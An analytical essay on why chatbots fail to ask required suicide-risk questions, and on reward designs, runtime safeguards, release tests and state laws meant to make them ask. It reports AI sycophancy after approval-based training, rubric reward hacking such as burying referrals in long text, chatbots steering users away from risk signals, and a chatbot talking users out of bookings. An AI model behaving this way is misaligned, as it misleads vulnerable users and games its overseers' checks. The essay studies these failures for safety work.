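On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which millions of people were using, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The company has said that user approval contributed to the change. The updated model flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

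OpenAI explained in May 2025 that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

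The ratings came from real people, so inaccurate simulated users were not the cause. The episode shows that training on user approval can make a well-tested model behave worse after a single update, and that users' first impressions may not reveal the change. It is weaker evidence about required questions, because OpenAI did not report whether the updated model asked about suicide less often, and because the update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Even with full access to the training, the company could only judge that several changes had probably combined to produce the problem.

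### Why a question may be missing

Preference training is one of at least four plausible explanations for why a chatbot omits a required question. Each explanation fits some of the test results but contradicts others.

Weak detection is the simplest explanation for why chatbots fail to ask about safety. A chatbot that misses a hint is unlikely to ask about it, and OLMo-2-32b named the risk in only about 27% of first replies to clients who disclosed past suicidal thoughts. But weak detection cannot explain the missing questions in the replies that Nepal and colleagues collected. Every chatbot in their study detected the danger well enough to recommend help, yet more than a quarter of first replies contained no question about safety.

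A developer may also have trained its chatbot to refer people elsewhere and leave assessment to professionals. Gemini 3.7 Flash's behavior is consistent with such a policy, since it included a referral in almost every reply and asked very few questions. The policy cannot explain every case, because companion apps seldom referred anyone, and GPT-4o moved on to its next topic in the intake interviews.

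Legal caution could produce the same behaviour as a referral policy. Nepal and colleagues note that since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Sentio University mentions that Illinois has prohibited AI from providing mental health services. A company's lawyers might reasonably regard a hotline number as safe and a series of questions about plans and means as close to a clinical assessment. But American companies selling general chatbots face much the same laws, and the rate at which their products asked after a refusal ranged from 2% to 100%, so if the law is responsible, the companies must be interpreting it very differently.

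Preference training fits the early VERA-MH results, in which chatbots did best at validating, and the friendly withdrawal of OLMo-2-32b. Weilnhammer and colleagues likewise suggest that developers reinforce supportive habits in the later stages of training, and that these habits then harm vulnerable users. But developers commonly train chatbots on preferences of some kind, and 13 of the 17 chatbots in the September 2026 test kept asking. Perhaps the preferences never discouraged the question, or perhaps safety training restored it. A chatbot's rate of asking, whether high or low, therefore does not show whether satisfaction rewards discourage the question.

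Testing more finished products will not separate these explanations, because the products differ in data, instructions, filters and training all at once. Controlled training experiments avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time. OLMo-2-32b allows a partly controlled comparison because its training data and code are public, and Judd and colleagues chose it partly so that others could investigate why it behaves as it does. Researchers could give the same seven disclosures to versions of the model from before and after preference training. If the earlier version invited users to continue just as rarely, preference training could not be what removed those invitations.

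## Building required questions into the training objective

A developer can reward a chatbot for asking a required question without knowing why the chatbot leaves it out. The training score needs a safety floor, a minimum standard under which a reply without the question always scores lower than one that asks it, however pleasant the reply is. There are at least five ways to write a safety floor into a reward, but some of them still let high satisfaction make up for a missing question.

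### Five ways to rank safety above satisfaction

In the table, m is the simulated user's satisfaction, from 0 to 1, and q is 1 if the reply asks the required question and 0 if it doesn't. The formulas apply only to conversations that a risk detector has flagged. The last column continues the earlier example, in which the reference model asks 60% of the time, asking lowers satisfaction from 0.7 to 0.6, and β is 0.05.

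| Method | What training maximises | Asking rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction alone | m | 17% |
| Fixed bonus | m + 0.23 × q | 95% |
| Constraint | average m, with the question missing in at most 5% of flagged conversations | 95% |
| Strict ordering | q first; m only breaks ties | 100% |
| Gate | q × m | over 99.9% |
| Rubric points | share of ten equal criteria met, one of them q | 60%, if asking loses one other point, such as one for a soothing tone |

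### The price of a question

The fixed bonus of 0.23 comes from the earlier formula. A 95% asking rate means odds of 19 to 1, so training has to multiply the starting odds of 1.5 by 12.7. That requires a net gain of 0.05 × ln 12.7, or about 0.13. Asking lowers the reward by 0.1, so the bonus has to be about 0.23. A penalty of 0.23 for leaving the question out would have the same effect.

The developer has to set the bonus in advance and may set it too low. If some simulated users dislike the question twice as much as expected, the model asks them 73% of the time, and if they dislike it three times as much, 27%. A bonus above 1 would solve this because satisfaction never exceeds 1, so every reply that asks the question would score higher than every reply that doesn't.

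A bonus doesn't help in conversations that the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses one risk conversation in ten, and the asking rate in those stays at 17%. The true asking rate is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 17%, or about 87%, and even a very large bonus could raise it only to 92%. Detectors probably miss the same indirect messages repeatedly. If the misses were random instead, a larger bonus could make up for them, because the same kind of message would earn the bonus most of the time.

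The detector's false alarms also affect training. If one conversation in 500 involves risk and the detector also flags 3% of the rest, about 94% of the bonuses go to questions put to people who are not at risk. Many such questions are acceptable under a protocol, but the bonus mostly trains the model on them.

### A constraint that adjusts its own price

*Safe RLHF* (2023) avoids setting the price by hand. Its developers trained one model to score how helpful a reply is and another to score how harmful it is, using separate human judgments. They wanted the most helpful policy whose every reply stayed below a harm limit. Because they could not easily guarantee that for every possible reply, they settled for a limit on the average:

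average reward − λ × (average cost − limit).

The cost is the harm score. The multiplier λ rises during training while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the example, where each missing question has a cost of 1, λ would settle at about 0.23 without anyone calculating it. If simulated users disliked the question twice as much, λ would rise to about 0.33.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies on the test set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier can't account for the whole drop, since the team also added new prompts on which the model had failed. But they also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights compromised either helpfulness or safety, and the moderate ones still performed worse than the adjustable multiplier.

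An average limit has a serious weakness, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call safety compensation. Take two replies with costs of −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. Their average is −2.5, so the policy passes, although one of the replies is unsafe. In one of the team's experiments, the starting model met the average limit while nearly half its replies were unsafe, and further training under that limit did not make it safer. Their alternative counts only the violations:

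average reward − λ × average of max(cost, 0).

A very safe reply then can't offset an unsafe one. Peng and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a safety limit on every reply, provided λ can grow without bound. In practice λ stays finite, and they report greater safety on nearly all prompts.

Each reply scores 1 if it omits a required question and 0 otherwise, so no reply can earn a negative score that offsets an omission elsewhere. But a policy can still offset frequent omissions in some conversations with near-perfect compliance in others and stay within the 5% limit. Suppose a fifth of flagged conversations contain only hints, and asking lowers the reward by 0.2 in those but not in conversations where the user has mentioned suicide outright. A policy that meets the 5% limit on average would ask in 99.5% of the explicit conversations but only 77% of the others. Averaging over all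 conversations, rather than only flagged ones, would be worse. If one conversation in 500 involves risk, a chatbot that never asks omits a required question only 0.2% of the time, which is well within the limit.

Later methods change Safe RLHF's guarantee or its algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and provides a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. All of these methods depend on the cost score. If that score doesn't count a missing question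 as a cost, a formal guarantee about the score doesn't ensure that the chatbot asks the question.

*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) proposes a constraint of this kind for behavioural health, without experiments, and suggests that its limit could represent tolerance for clinically unsafe actions or for user distress. But a limit on distress could discourage the chatbot from asking about suicide, even though the limit is meant to improve safety. The cost therefore has to depend on what the chatbot did, not on how the user felt about it.

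### Strict ordering and gates

Under a strict ordering, training first finds the policies with the highest safety score and then picks the one of these that users like best. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present algorithms for this and prove that they converge to policies that are optimal in that sense. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) cautions that such orderings are still difficult to optimise and suit only goals that cannot be traded off.

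Exact ties between whole policies are also rare. If one policy asks the required questions in 99.0% of flagged conversations and another in 99.1%, satisfaction has no influence on the choice. Allowing a small tolerance fixes this, but it turns the ordering back into a constraint.

Individual replies are easier to order. When building pairs for preference optimisation, a developer can rank any reply that asks the required question above any that doesn't, and use satisfaction to rank replies that both ask it. This helps to select the kindest wording, but it may also select questions that invite a "no", so the safety score has to cover wording as well.

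A gate multiplies the two scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward is helpfulness × safety, each between 0 and 1. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse unsafe requests, the gated model was safer on requests that could be either innocent or harmful, and about as safe on the rest. The roughly 9,000 test prompts covered topics such as crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data, so the results give little evidence about suicidal users.

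Because OpenAI's safety score can take intermediate values, helpfulness can still offset a minor violation. A fully helpful reply with a safety score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, while a fully safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.5 gets only 0.5. *CARE* (2026) prevents this by multiplying the reward by yes-or-no checks, so a single failure reduces it to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if the reply fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

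A simple gate on a mood score, q × m, protects the most distressed users least. If a simulated user's satisfaction would end at 0.6 after the question, the reward for asking is 0.6 higher than for not asking. If it would end at 0.05, the difference is only 0.05, and the asking rate is 80%. If the question ends the conversation with a score of zero, both replies receive zero reward and the rate stays at 60%. Replacing q × m with q × (1 + m) fixes this because the reward for asking is then at least 1, whatever the user's mood.

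Gates can also be hard to learn from. Suppose a model asks the required question in only 2% of its replies, and the algorithm samples eight replies to each message. About 85% of the time, none of the eight will include the question. All eight then earn zero, so the algorithm has no difference in reward to learn from. Such a model needs examples of good questions before it starts training on the gate.

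### When a checklist becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. The reward is usually the weighted share that a reply meets:

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where s is 1 for a criterion met and 0 otherwise, and w is its weight. Clinicians can read and correct such a list, which makes it attractive for crisis conversations. But points for easy criteria can make up for missing the one that matters.

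*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the damage in medical advice, using a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on summed rubric points. The model's score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

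The incentive was visible before training. When the developers edited answers to 300 clinical cases, merely naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, no more than rewording an answer could. In a crisis conversation, a reply could similarly omit the question about suicide and make up the lost points by mentioning a breathing exercise and a sleep tip.

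The proposed remedy is to group the criteria, so that a group counts only if the reply meets all of them and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised it to 34.9, while making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped, so adding up the points was a large part of the problem. Partial credit within each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the results favour grouping but not necessarily the all-or-nothing rule. An AI judge produced these scores, and it scored only single replies.

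*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that even a strong judge can favour a worse model when the rubric leaves out important failures. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family grades the same replies every 20 training steps, and the researchers measure the share of criteria that only the training judge considers met. If that share rises for the suicide question, the model may be learning to write something that only the training judge accepts as a question.

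### CoPoLLM

Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, put a high-risk penalty into a system for emotional support. CoPoLLM looks for distorted thinking, such as expecting the worst, and responds with techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. At each turn, a small network chooses one of ten strategies. Unlike DeepSAGE, which had no crisis option, it can choose crisis intervention. The reward has three parts:

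w₁ × improvement + w₂ × match + w₃ × safety.

A language model judges how far the simulated client has improved. Fixed rules supply the other two parts of the reward. The technique that best matches the client's distortion earns 1.8 points, or 3 if the distortion is severe, and a mismatch loses 0.5. In a high-risk conversation, crisis intervention earns 4 points and anything else loses 1. Crisis intervention with a client who is not at risk loses 2.

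Zhong and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that if the probability of each strategy depends exponentially on its expected value, the probability of crisis intervention in a high-risk conversation approaches 1 as the penalty for anything else grows without limit. They present this as motivation rather than a guarantee, because real penalties are finite. Their penalty was 1 point, and most of the incentive comes from the 4-point bonus. If the parts add up with equal weights, crisis intervention earns 3.5 points in a severe high-risk case and the best-matched technique earns 2. A large enough difference in improvement could reverse that order, so the bonus strongly favors crisis intervention but doesn't ensure that it always earns the most.

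In tests on 938 high-risk samples, crisis intervention had the highest expected value in 90.8% of them. The policy chose it in 80.7% of the high-risk samples and in 3.05% of normal samples. Random exploration may explain most of the difference, because late in training the policy still chose at random one time in ten, which alone would lower the figure from 90.8% to about 83%.

The main weakness is that the policy's input combined the client's message with the experts' labels, including the true risk level. The 90.8% therefore doesn't measure whether the policy can recognise danger. Even with the label "high risk" in its input every time, the policy assigned a higher value to another strategy in one case out of eleven, an error that a one-line rule using that label would have avoided.

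Without the label, the same reward would discourage intervention when the risk is uncertain. Suppose a client is at high risk with probability p. On the safety part of the reward alone, crisis intervention averages 4p − 2(1 − p) and anything else averages −p, so intervening has the higher average reward only when p is above 29%. If another technique would also get 1.8 points for a good match, p has to exceed 54%. That may be a sensible threshold for sending someone to an emergency room, but it is far too high for asking a question, which is a good reason to reward the question separately.

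In a second stage, the team trained language models to make their own assessment of the client and write replies that follow the chosen strategies. Depending on the base model, they misclassified 20.3% to 40.7% of high-risk samples as less serious. The best of the 15 competing systems missed 39.0%. A detector that missed 20.3% would lower the true asking rate in the bonus example to about 79%.

Without the safety reward, the share of high-risk samples that one version missed rose from 31% to 64%. Removing the reward for simulated improvement raised GPT-4o's rating of how well the replies handled safety from 4.02 to 4.30 out of 5, although missed cases also rose slightly, to 34%. Rewarding improvement may therefore lead to replies with less crisis work, but the change is too small to be sure. The one crisis reply that the team prints from CoPoLLM includes a question about whether the client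 is having thoughts of self-harm right now, then recommends a hotline or hospital. The team did not count how often the replies include this question.

### Passing the rule without helping

If the reward checks only whether a reply contains a question, training favours the easiest ways to pass. The model might add a stock sentence about suicide to the end of every message, or put a question in the middle of a long list of advice, where few people would answer it. In one example printed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the advice to call emergency services first appears after 2,165 characters.

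A model can also ask a good question and then ignore the answer, as GPT-4o did in several of the psychiatric intake interviews. Scoring only the questions would give those interviews full marks.

The detector creates a less obvious loophole because it reads the user's messages, which the chatbot influences. If the chatbot steers tired users towards sleep advice, their messages will contain fewer open signs of risk, and the rule will apply less often. Williams and Carroll saw something similar when their chatbot, no longer able to lie about bookings, began talking users out of booking. To prevent this, the developer should use the messages that came before the chatbot's reply to decide whether a question is due.

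A developer who writes the personas knows which ones are suicidal, and might give the bonus only when the model asks those personas the question. This would defeat the purpose. If one in 20 senders of an ambiguous message is at risk, a bonus of 0.23 would average only about 0.01, and the developer would need a bonus of about 4.5 to reach 95%. Protocols require the question because of what a person has said or done, and the reward should depend on the same things. The hidden persona is still useful for finding messages that the detector misses.

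The opposite failure is questioning people who show no sign of risk. The satisfaction reward already penalises needless questions when the detector flags no risk, so an extra penalty such as CoPoLLM's may penalise them twice. Rules against repetition need particular care. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains models in simulated medical consultations, includes a yes-or-no check that the model does not repeat questions. This is sensible for taking a medical history, but it could penalise a clinician who gently asks again after a patient says "not really". The rubric that Bentley and colleagues tested marks down repeated safety questions only when there is no sign of increased risk.

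### Scoring the timing and the response

The rule therefore has to follow the conversation. One version, based on what the protocols have in common, might look like this:

| Moment | Earns credit | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of risk | A direct question in the next reply | Comfort alone, or a question that invites a "no" |
| User says yes | Acknowledging it, then asking about current danger, plan, intent, means and past attempts | A hotline number and a change of subject |
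| User gives a vague answer | Asking again in other words | Treating the answer as a "no" |
| User clearly says no | Accepting it, asking once about past attempts and staying with the person's problem | Repeating the question at every turn |
| New sign appears later | Asking again | Relying on the earlier "no" |

*VERA-MH* includes the immediacy of the risk among the things a chatbot has to confirm, because it determines the appropriate response. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a rubric for conversations with adolescents, a chatbot that learns of immediate danger should direct the teenager to a crisis line or emergency services in its next reply, and keep encouraging the teenager to contact them until the teenager is safe.

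Putting the whole table behind one gate would make it very hard to learn. Suppose a model asks the first question 60% of the time and each of four follow-up questions half the time, independently. It asks all five in fewer than 4% of conversations, and in about 74% of groups of eight conversations, none receives any reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same difficulty. When its developers merged all their criteria into one group, about two-thirds of the sampled groups had identical rewards. A developer could instead gate only the first question, give points for each follow-up, and require all the follow-ups together once the model asks most of them.

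### Who writes the rule

In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settle the rules for a mental-health chatbot. The trainees marked 94 user messages independently and answered written questions about the design. They agreed on whether the rule about crisis resources applied in 80 of the 94 cases. Their agreement score was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One disagreement showed that nobody had decided whether self-injury without suicidal intent should trigger the rule, and one of the trainees then decided in writing that it should. Software checked that the finished rules were consistent with one another.

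The four rules cover crisis resources, referrals, medication doses and encouragement of self-harm, but none requires a question. A reply could satisfy all four by offering a hotline number and a referral without ever asking about suicide. Similarly, in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), pointing to crisis lines counts towards the best mark for avoiding harm, while clarifying questions count on another scale. If a developer averaged such scales, a high score on one could make up for a low score on the other.

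Training on clear rules also requires a reliable judge. When Lyu and colleagues gave the rules to an AI judge, it wrongly marked 55 of 65 replies as lacking a crisis resource. The same model answered correctly for 54 of those 55 when asked only whether the resource was there. Using the judge's verdicts as a reward would have penalized replies for following the rule. It seems safer to ask the judge narrow questions, such as whether the reply asks about suicidal thoughts, and to combine the answers with a fixed formula.

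That approach raised false alarms about crisis resources in 48.1% of the cases where the trainees saw no violation, compared with 28.4% for the judge. The system treated anything uncertain as a risk, and after a revision of the rules and prompts, it blocked 16.0% of replies to borderline health questions, up from 6.0%. The trainees saw these figures and kept the cautious setting. Such caution does much less harm when it adds one question than when it replaces a whole reply with a standard message.

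People who have been suicidal could decide what clinicians are less able to judge, such as which wordings sound like a form and how soon after a "no" a second question feels like an interrogation. They will not all agree, so developers could have each of them independently mark the same conversations as the clinicians and treat any disagreement as a sign that the rule is unclear. Once clinicians have decided which replies are acceptable, these ratings could replace the simulated user's satisfaction in choosing among them.

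## Enforcing and testing required questions after training

Even a model trained with a good safety floor will sometimes leave out a required question. Developers can add safeguards that run alongside the finished model and work regardless of the reward used to train it. Before releasing each new version, they can also test whether it still asks the required questions.

### A program that decides when to ask

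A risk detector checks each message as it arrives. When it finds signs of risk, it can hand the conversation to another model that the developer has prepared for crises, or to ordinary software that works through a fixed sequence of questions. The chatbot may still write the replies, but the software determines which question comes next and blocks any reply that omits it.

For each required question, the program needs to record whether it was asked and how the user responded. A user may say yes or no, answer vaguely, refuse to answer, or ignore the question. A language model has to classify these responses and will sometimes make mistakes.

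The detector limits what such a program can achieve, just as it limits a training bonus. Suppose it recognises 90% of risk conversations and the program gets the question asked in 99% of those. A model that asks unaided 60% of the time would then ask in about 95% of all risk conversations. If preference training has cut the unaided rate to 17%, the overall rate falls only to about 91%. The overall rate therefore shows little of the damage, which affects people whose hints were too faint for the detector.

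### One conversation, from the first sign to the handover

In an invented conversation, a user who has been talking about work writes, "I'm just so tired of everything." The detector flags the message, and the program opens a record of the five required questions. The chatbot offers sympathy and asks whether the user has been having thoughts of suicide.

The user answers, "Not really." The program records this as a vague answer, so the chatbot has to ask again in different words. It replies that "not really" can mean several things, and asks whether there have been moments, even short ones, when the user thought about ending their life. A program that accepted only yes or no would probably have recorded a no and dropped the subject.

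"Sometimes, at night," the user writes. "But I wouldn't do anything." Immediate danger now comes first, so the chatbot asks whether the user has done anything to hurt themselves today. A yes would end the sequence and lead straight to emergency help. The user says no. The chatbot then asks whether they have made any plan, and the user writes that they don't want to talk about that. The record now looks like this:

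| Required question | Answer so far | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of suicide | Yes, after a vague first answer | Asks again only if something changes |
| Plan | Refused | Leaves it open and returns to it later |
| Intent | Denied, before anyone asked | Asks directly |
| Access to means | Not asked | Asks when the user is willing to go on |
| Past attempts | Not asked | Asks, whatever the other answers are |

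NIMH counts a young patient's refusal to answer as a positive screen, and a chatbot that doesn't know the user's age has good reason to do the same. The chatbot can accept the refusal without immediately repeating the question, explain that the answer would affect what kind of help is useful, and offer to connect the user with a crisis line or keep talking.

If the user then wants help with a job application, the chatbot helps. But the question stays marked as open in the record, and the program brings it back a few messages later, or sooner if a new sign of risk appears. Such a record should prevent a failure seen in the September 2026 tests, where many of the chatbots stopped asking as soon as the subject changed.

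If the user agrees to talk to a counsellor, the program can pass on a short summary with their permission, so they don't have to start again. A hotline link is a much weaker transfer, because the user has to contact the hotline themselves and the chatbot may never receive confirmation that they did.

### When 15% of alarms are true

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and 2 in every 1,000 involve suicide risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches 1,800 of the 2,000 risk conversations. It also raises a false alarm in 9,980 of the other 998,000. About 15% of the 11,780 alarms are true.

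Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the assistant asks a gentle question, 1% of ordinary conversations will include a question the user didn't need, which seems worth it to reach 1,800 people. If the alarm leads to an emergency call, 85% of the calls will send police or an ambulance to someone who is not at risk. A person with no suicidal thoughts who has 300 conversations a year would have a 95% chance of at least one such visit, assuming the detector's errors are independent.

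The question also works as a second test. Suppose 70% of the people at risk say yes when the chatbot asks, and the program also records a yes from 2% of the others, some of whom are joking. That leaves about 1,460 conversations, of which 86% involve real risk. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take trained staff about 15 eight-hour shifts a day, compared with 123 for all the original alarms. But this process would miss 740 of the 2,000 risk conversations, 540 because the user doesn't say yes and 200 because the detector raises no alarm.

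Because an unneeded question places little burden on the user, developers can set a lower threshold for asking one than for more drastic responses. A threshold that caught 98% of risk conversations at 95% specificity would prompt about 25 unneeded questions for every needed one. That ratio would be acceptable for questions under many protocols, but no protocol should allow it for sending an ambulance.

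### What developers say they run

According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI had begun routing conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which the company said apply safety guidelines more consistently.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further safeguard called safety summaries. A model trained for the task writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations.

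These notes resemble the record in the invented conversation, but OpenAI presents them as background, not as a list of unanswered questions. Its examples of a safe response are de-escalating, withholding harmful details and suggesting safer alternatives; they do not include asking about suicide.

Anthropic's published protocol relies on detection and referral. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes the detector in its consumer app as a small AI model that scans active conversations, including fiction centred on suicide. When it finds signs of risk, the app shows a banner with helplines supplied by ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support. Users may also see a short digital safety plan, according to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*.

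The protocol describes Claude as no substitute for clinical care and lists no questions that it must ask. Yet in the September 2026 tests, Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a user refused outside help. Because the company never promised that Claude would ask, outsiders can't hold the company to it if the next version stops.

Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Claude* (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources, including a direct way to call or text 988, and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. This independently confirms that Claude made the referral, but it doesn't show how often Claude asked the required questions.

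### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give a harmful answer many messages later.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, describes a 40-turn test by OpenAI. The share of desirable responses from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 fell as earlier messages accumulated, while the October version stayed more stable. Developers can evidently reduce the decline, but real conversations can be far longer than the test. Morrin and colleagues cite a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including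 more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI reports that its 2026 changes improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. When the signs of risk were spread over separate conversations, the improvement on GPT-5.5 Instant was 39%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could take a model from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 64% to 96%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe in the first case and 4% in the second.

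A record stored outside the model stays intact however long the conversation gets. The detector and the model that sorts the answers could still perform worse as it goes on, so developers need to test them late in conversations too.

### Tests before each release

The most direct test is to give the model the same conversations about suicide risk before and after each round of preference training and count the required questions it asks. The count must exclude ordinary conversations because they would hide even a large drop.

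Developers should test the model first without the run-time safeguards and then with them. Otherwise, a program that inserts a required question can hide the fact that the model has stopped asking it.

Using the same conversations for both versions also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version asks the question in 950 of 1,000 conversations and the new one asks it in 930. If the developer treats these as two separate samples, the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). If the developer instead compares the versions conversation by conversation and finds that the new one dropped the question in 50 and added it in 30, a test based on those 80 changes gives p = 0.03.

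Such tests can miss a series of small losses. If a developer dismisses a fall of one percentage point per round as noise, the total loss can reach ten points after ten rounds. The developer therefore needs to compare each new version with a fixed early version as well as with its predecessor.

A model that passes all 300 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). In October 2025, roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week had conversations that contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At a 1% failure rate, about 12,000 of them would not be asked the question each week. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

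Tests based on the same scenario often have correlated results, so they carry less information than the same number of independent tests. Suppose a developer writes 30 variations on each of ten scenarios, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 tests then carry about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to nearly 7%. Writing new scenarios lowers that limit far more than rewording existing ones.

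Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to score whole dialogues turn by turn and to check short tests against longer, more realistic ones. For required questions, evaluators would start some tests at the first message and others after 40 or 100 messages, and include users who answer vaguely, refuse to answer or change the subject. Morrin and colleagues also warn that a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as a test once developers train on it, so developers have to keep some conversations out of training permanently. They can use a separate set of ordinary conversations to check whether the new version asks these questions of people who have given no sign of risk.

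### Whether a chatbot should assess risk at all

A clinician who asks about suicide has a professional duty to act on the answer and colleagues to call on, whereas a chatbot has no clinical responsibility, and there may be nobody to act if a user discloses a plan at night. Common Sense Media argues that a general assistant "can't reliably calibrate its role" between giving information, listening and referring people elsewhere, and advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

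The answers may also mislead. Morrin and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. A chatbot that takes a "no" at face value could falsely reassure both the user and anyone who later reads the conversation.

Privacy is another objection, because a record of someone's suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts is among the most sensitive kinds of personal data. Users who expect the chatbot to tell their parents or the police may deny everything. Companies also have legal reasons for caution. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that lawyers intend to file more.

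But a chatbot that doesn't ask is still involved, because the user has already told it something, and most young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots have told nobody else that they do so. A chatbot that replies with only a hotline number also gives the same response to someone who is worn out and someone who has already harmed themselves. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out of the room when the conversation gets difficult. They note that people often improve during supported contact with a crisis line, but concede that this doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

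The objections are strongest against a chatbot that uses the answers to rate a person's risk or declare them safe. They are much weaker against asking whether someone is thinking of suicide and whether they are in danger now, questions that Samaritans volunteers ask without being clinicians. Questions about plans, means and past attempts need stronger justification because they collect more private information. They are worth asking if the answer changes what the chatbot does next, such as giving an emergency number instead of a helpline, advising on how to put distance between the person and the means, or writing a summary for a counsellor.

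### What the law requires

American state laws on companion chatbots generally require operators to refer users to crisis services, but the main ones do not expressly require the chatbot to ask about suicide. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 laws they compared require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and make such referrals. New York's law has applied since November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

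The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Operators may offer a companion chatbot only if they maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these notices they issued. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

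A count of referrals doesn't measure whether a model asks the required questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral and rarely asked about safety, but it would score very well on such a count.

Two provisions of SB 243 are hard to reconcile. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and established methods such as the C-SSRS work by asking questions. But operators must also report their protocols for prohibiting "a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, that prohibition could cover a chatbot's question about suicide. Legislators presumably meant to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, but a cautious lawyer might see the wording as a reason for a chatbot not to ask users about it.

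In September 2026, California added a law for users under 18. It is named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose death Morrin and colleagues describe. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), most of the law's duties begin in July 2027, and operators must provide a crisis referral. If they determine that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, they must also either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents, but the statute allows them to provide the crisis-line connection instead.

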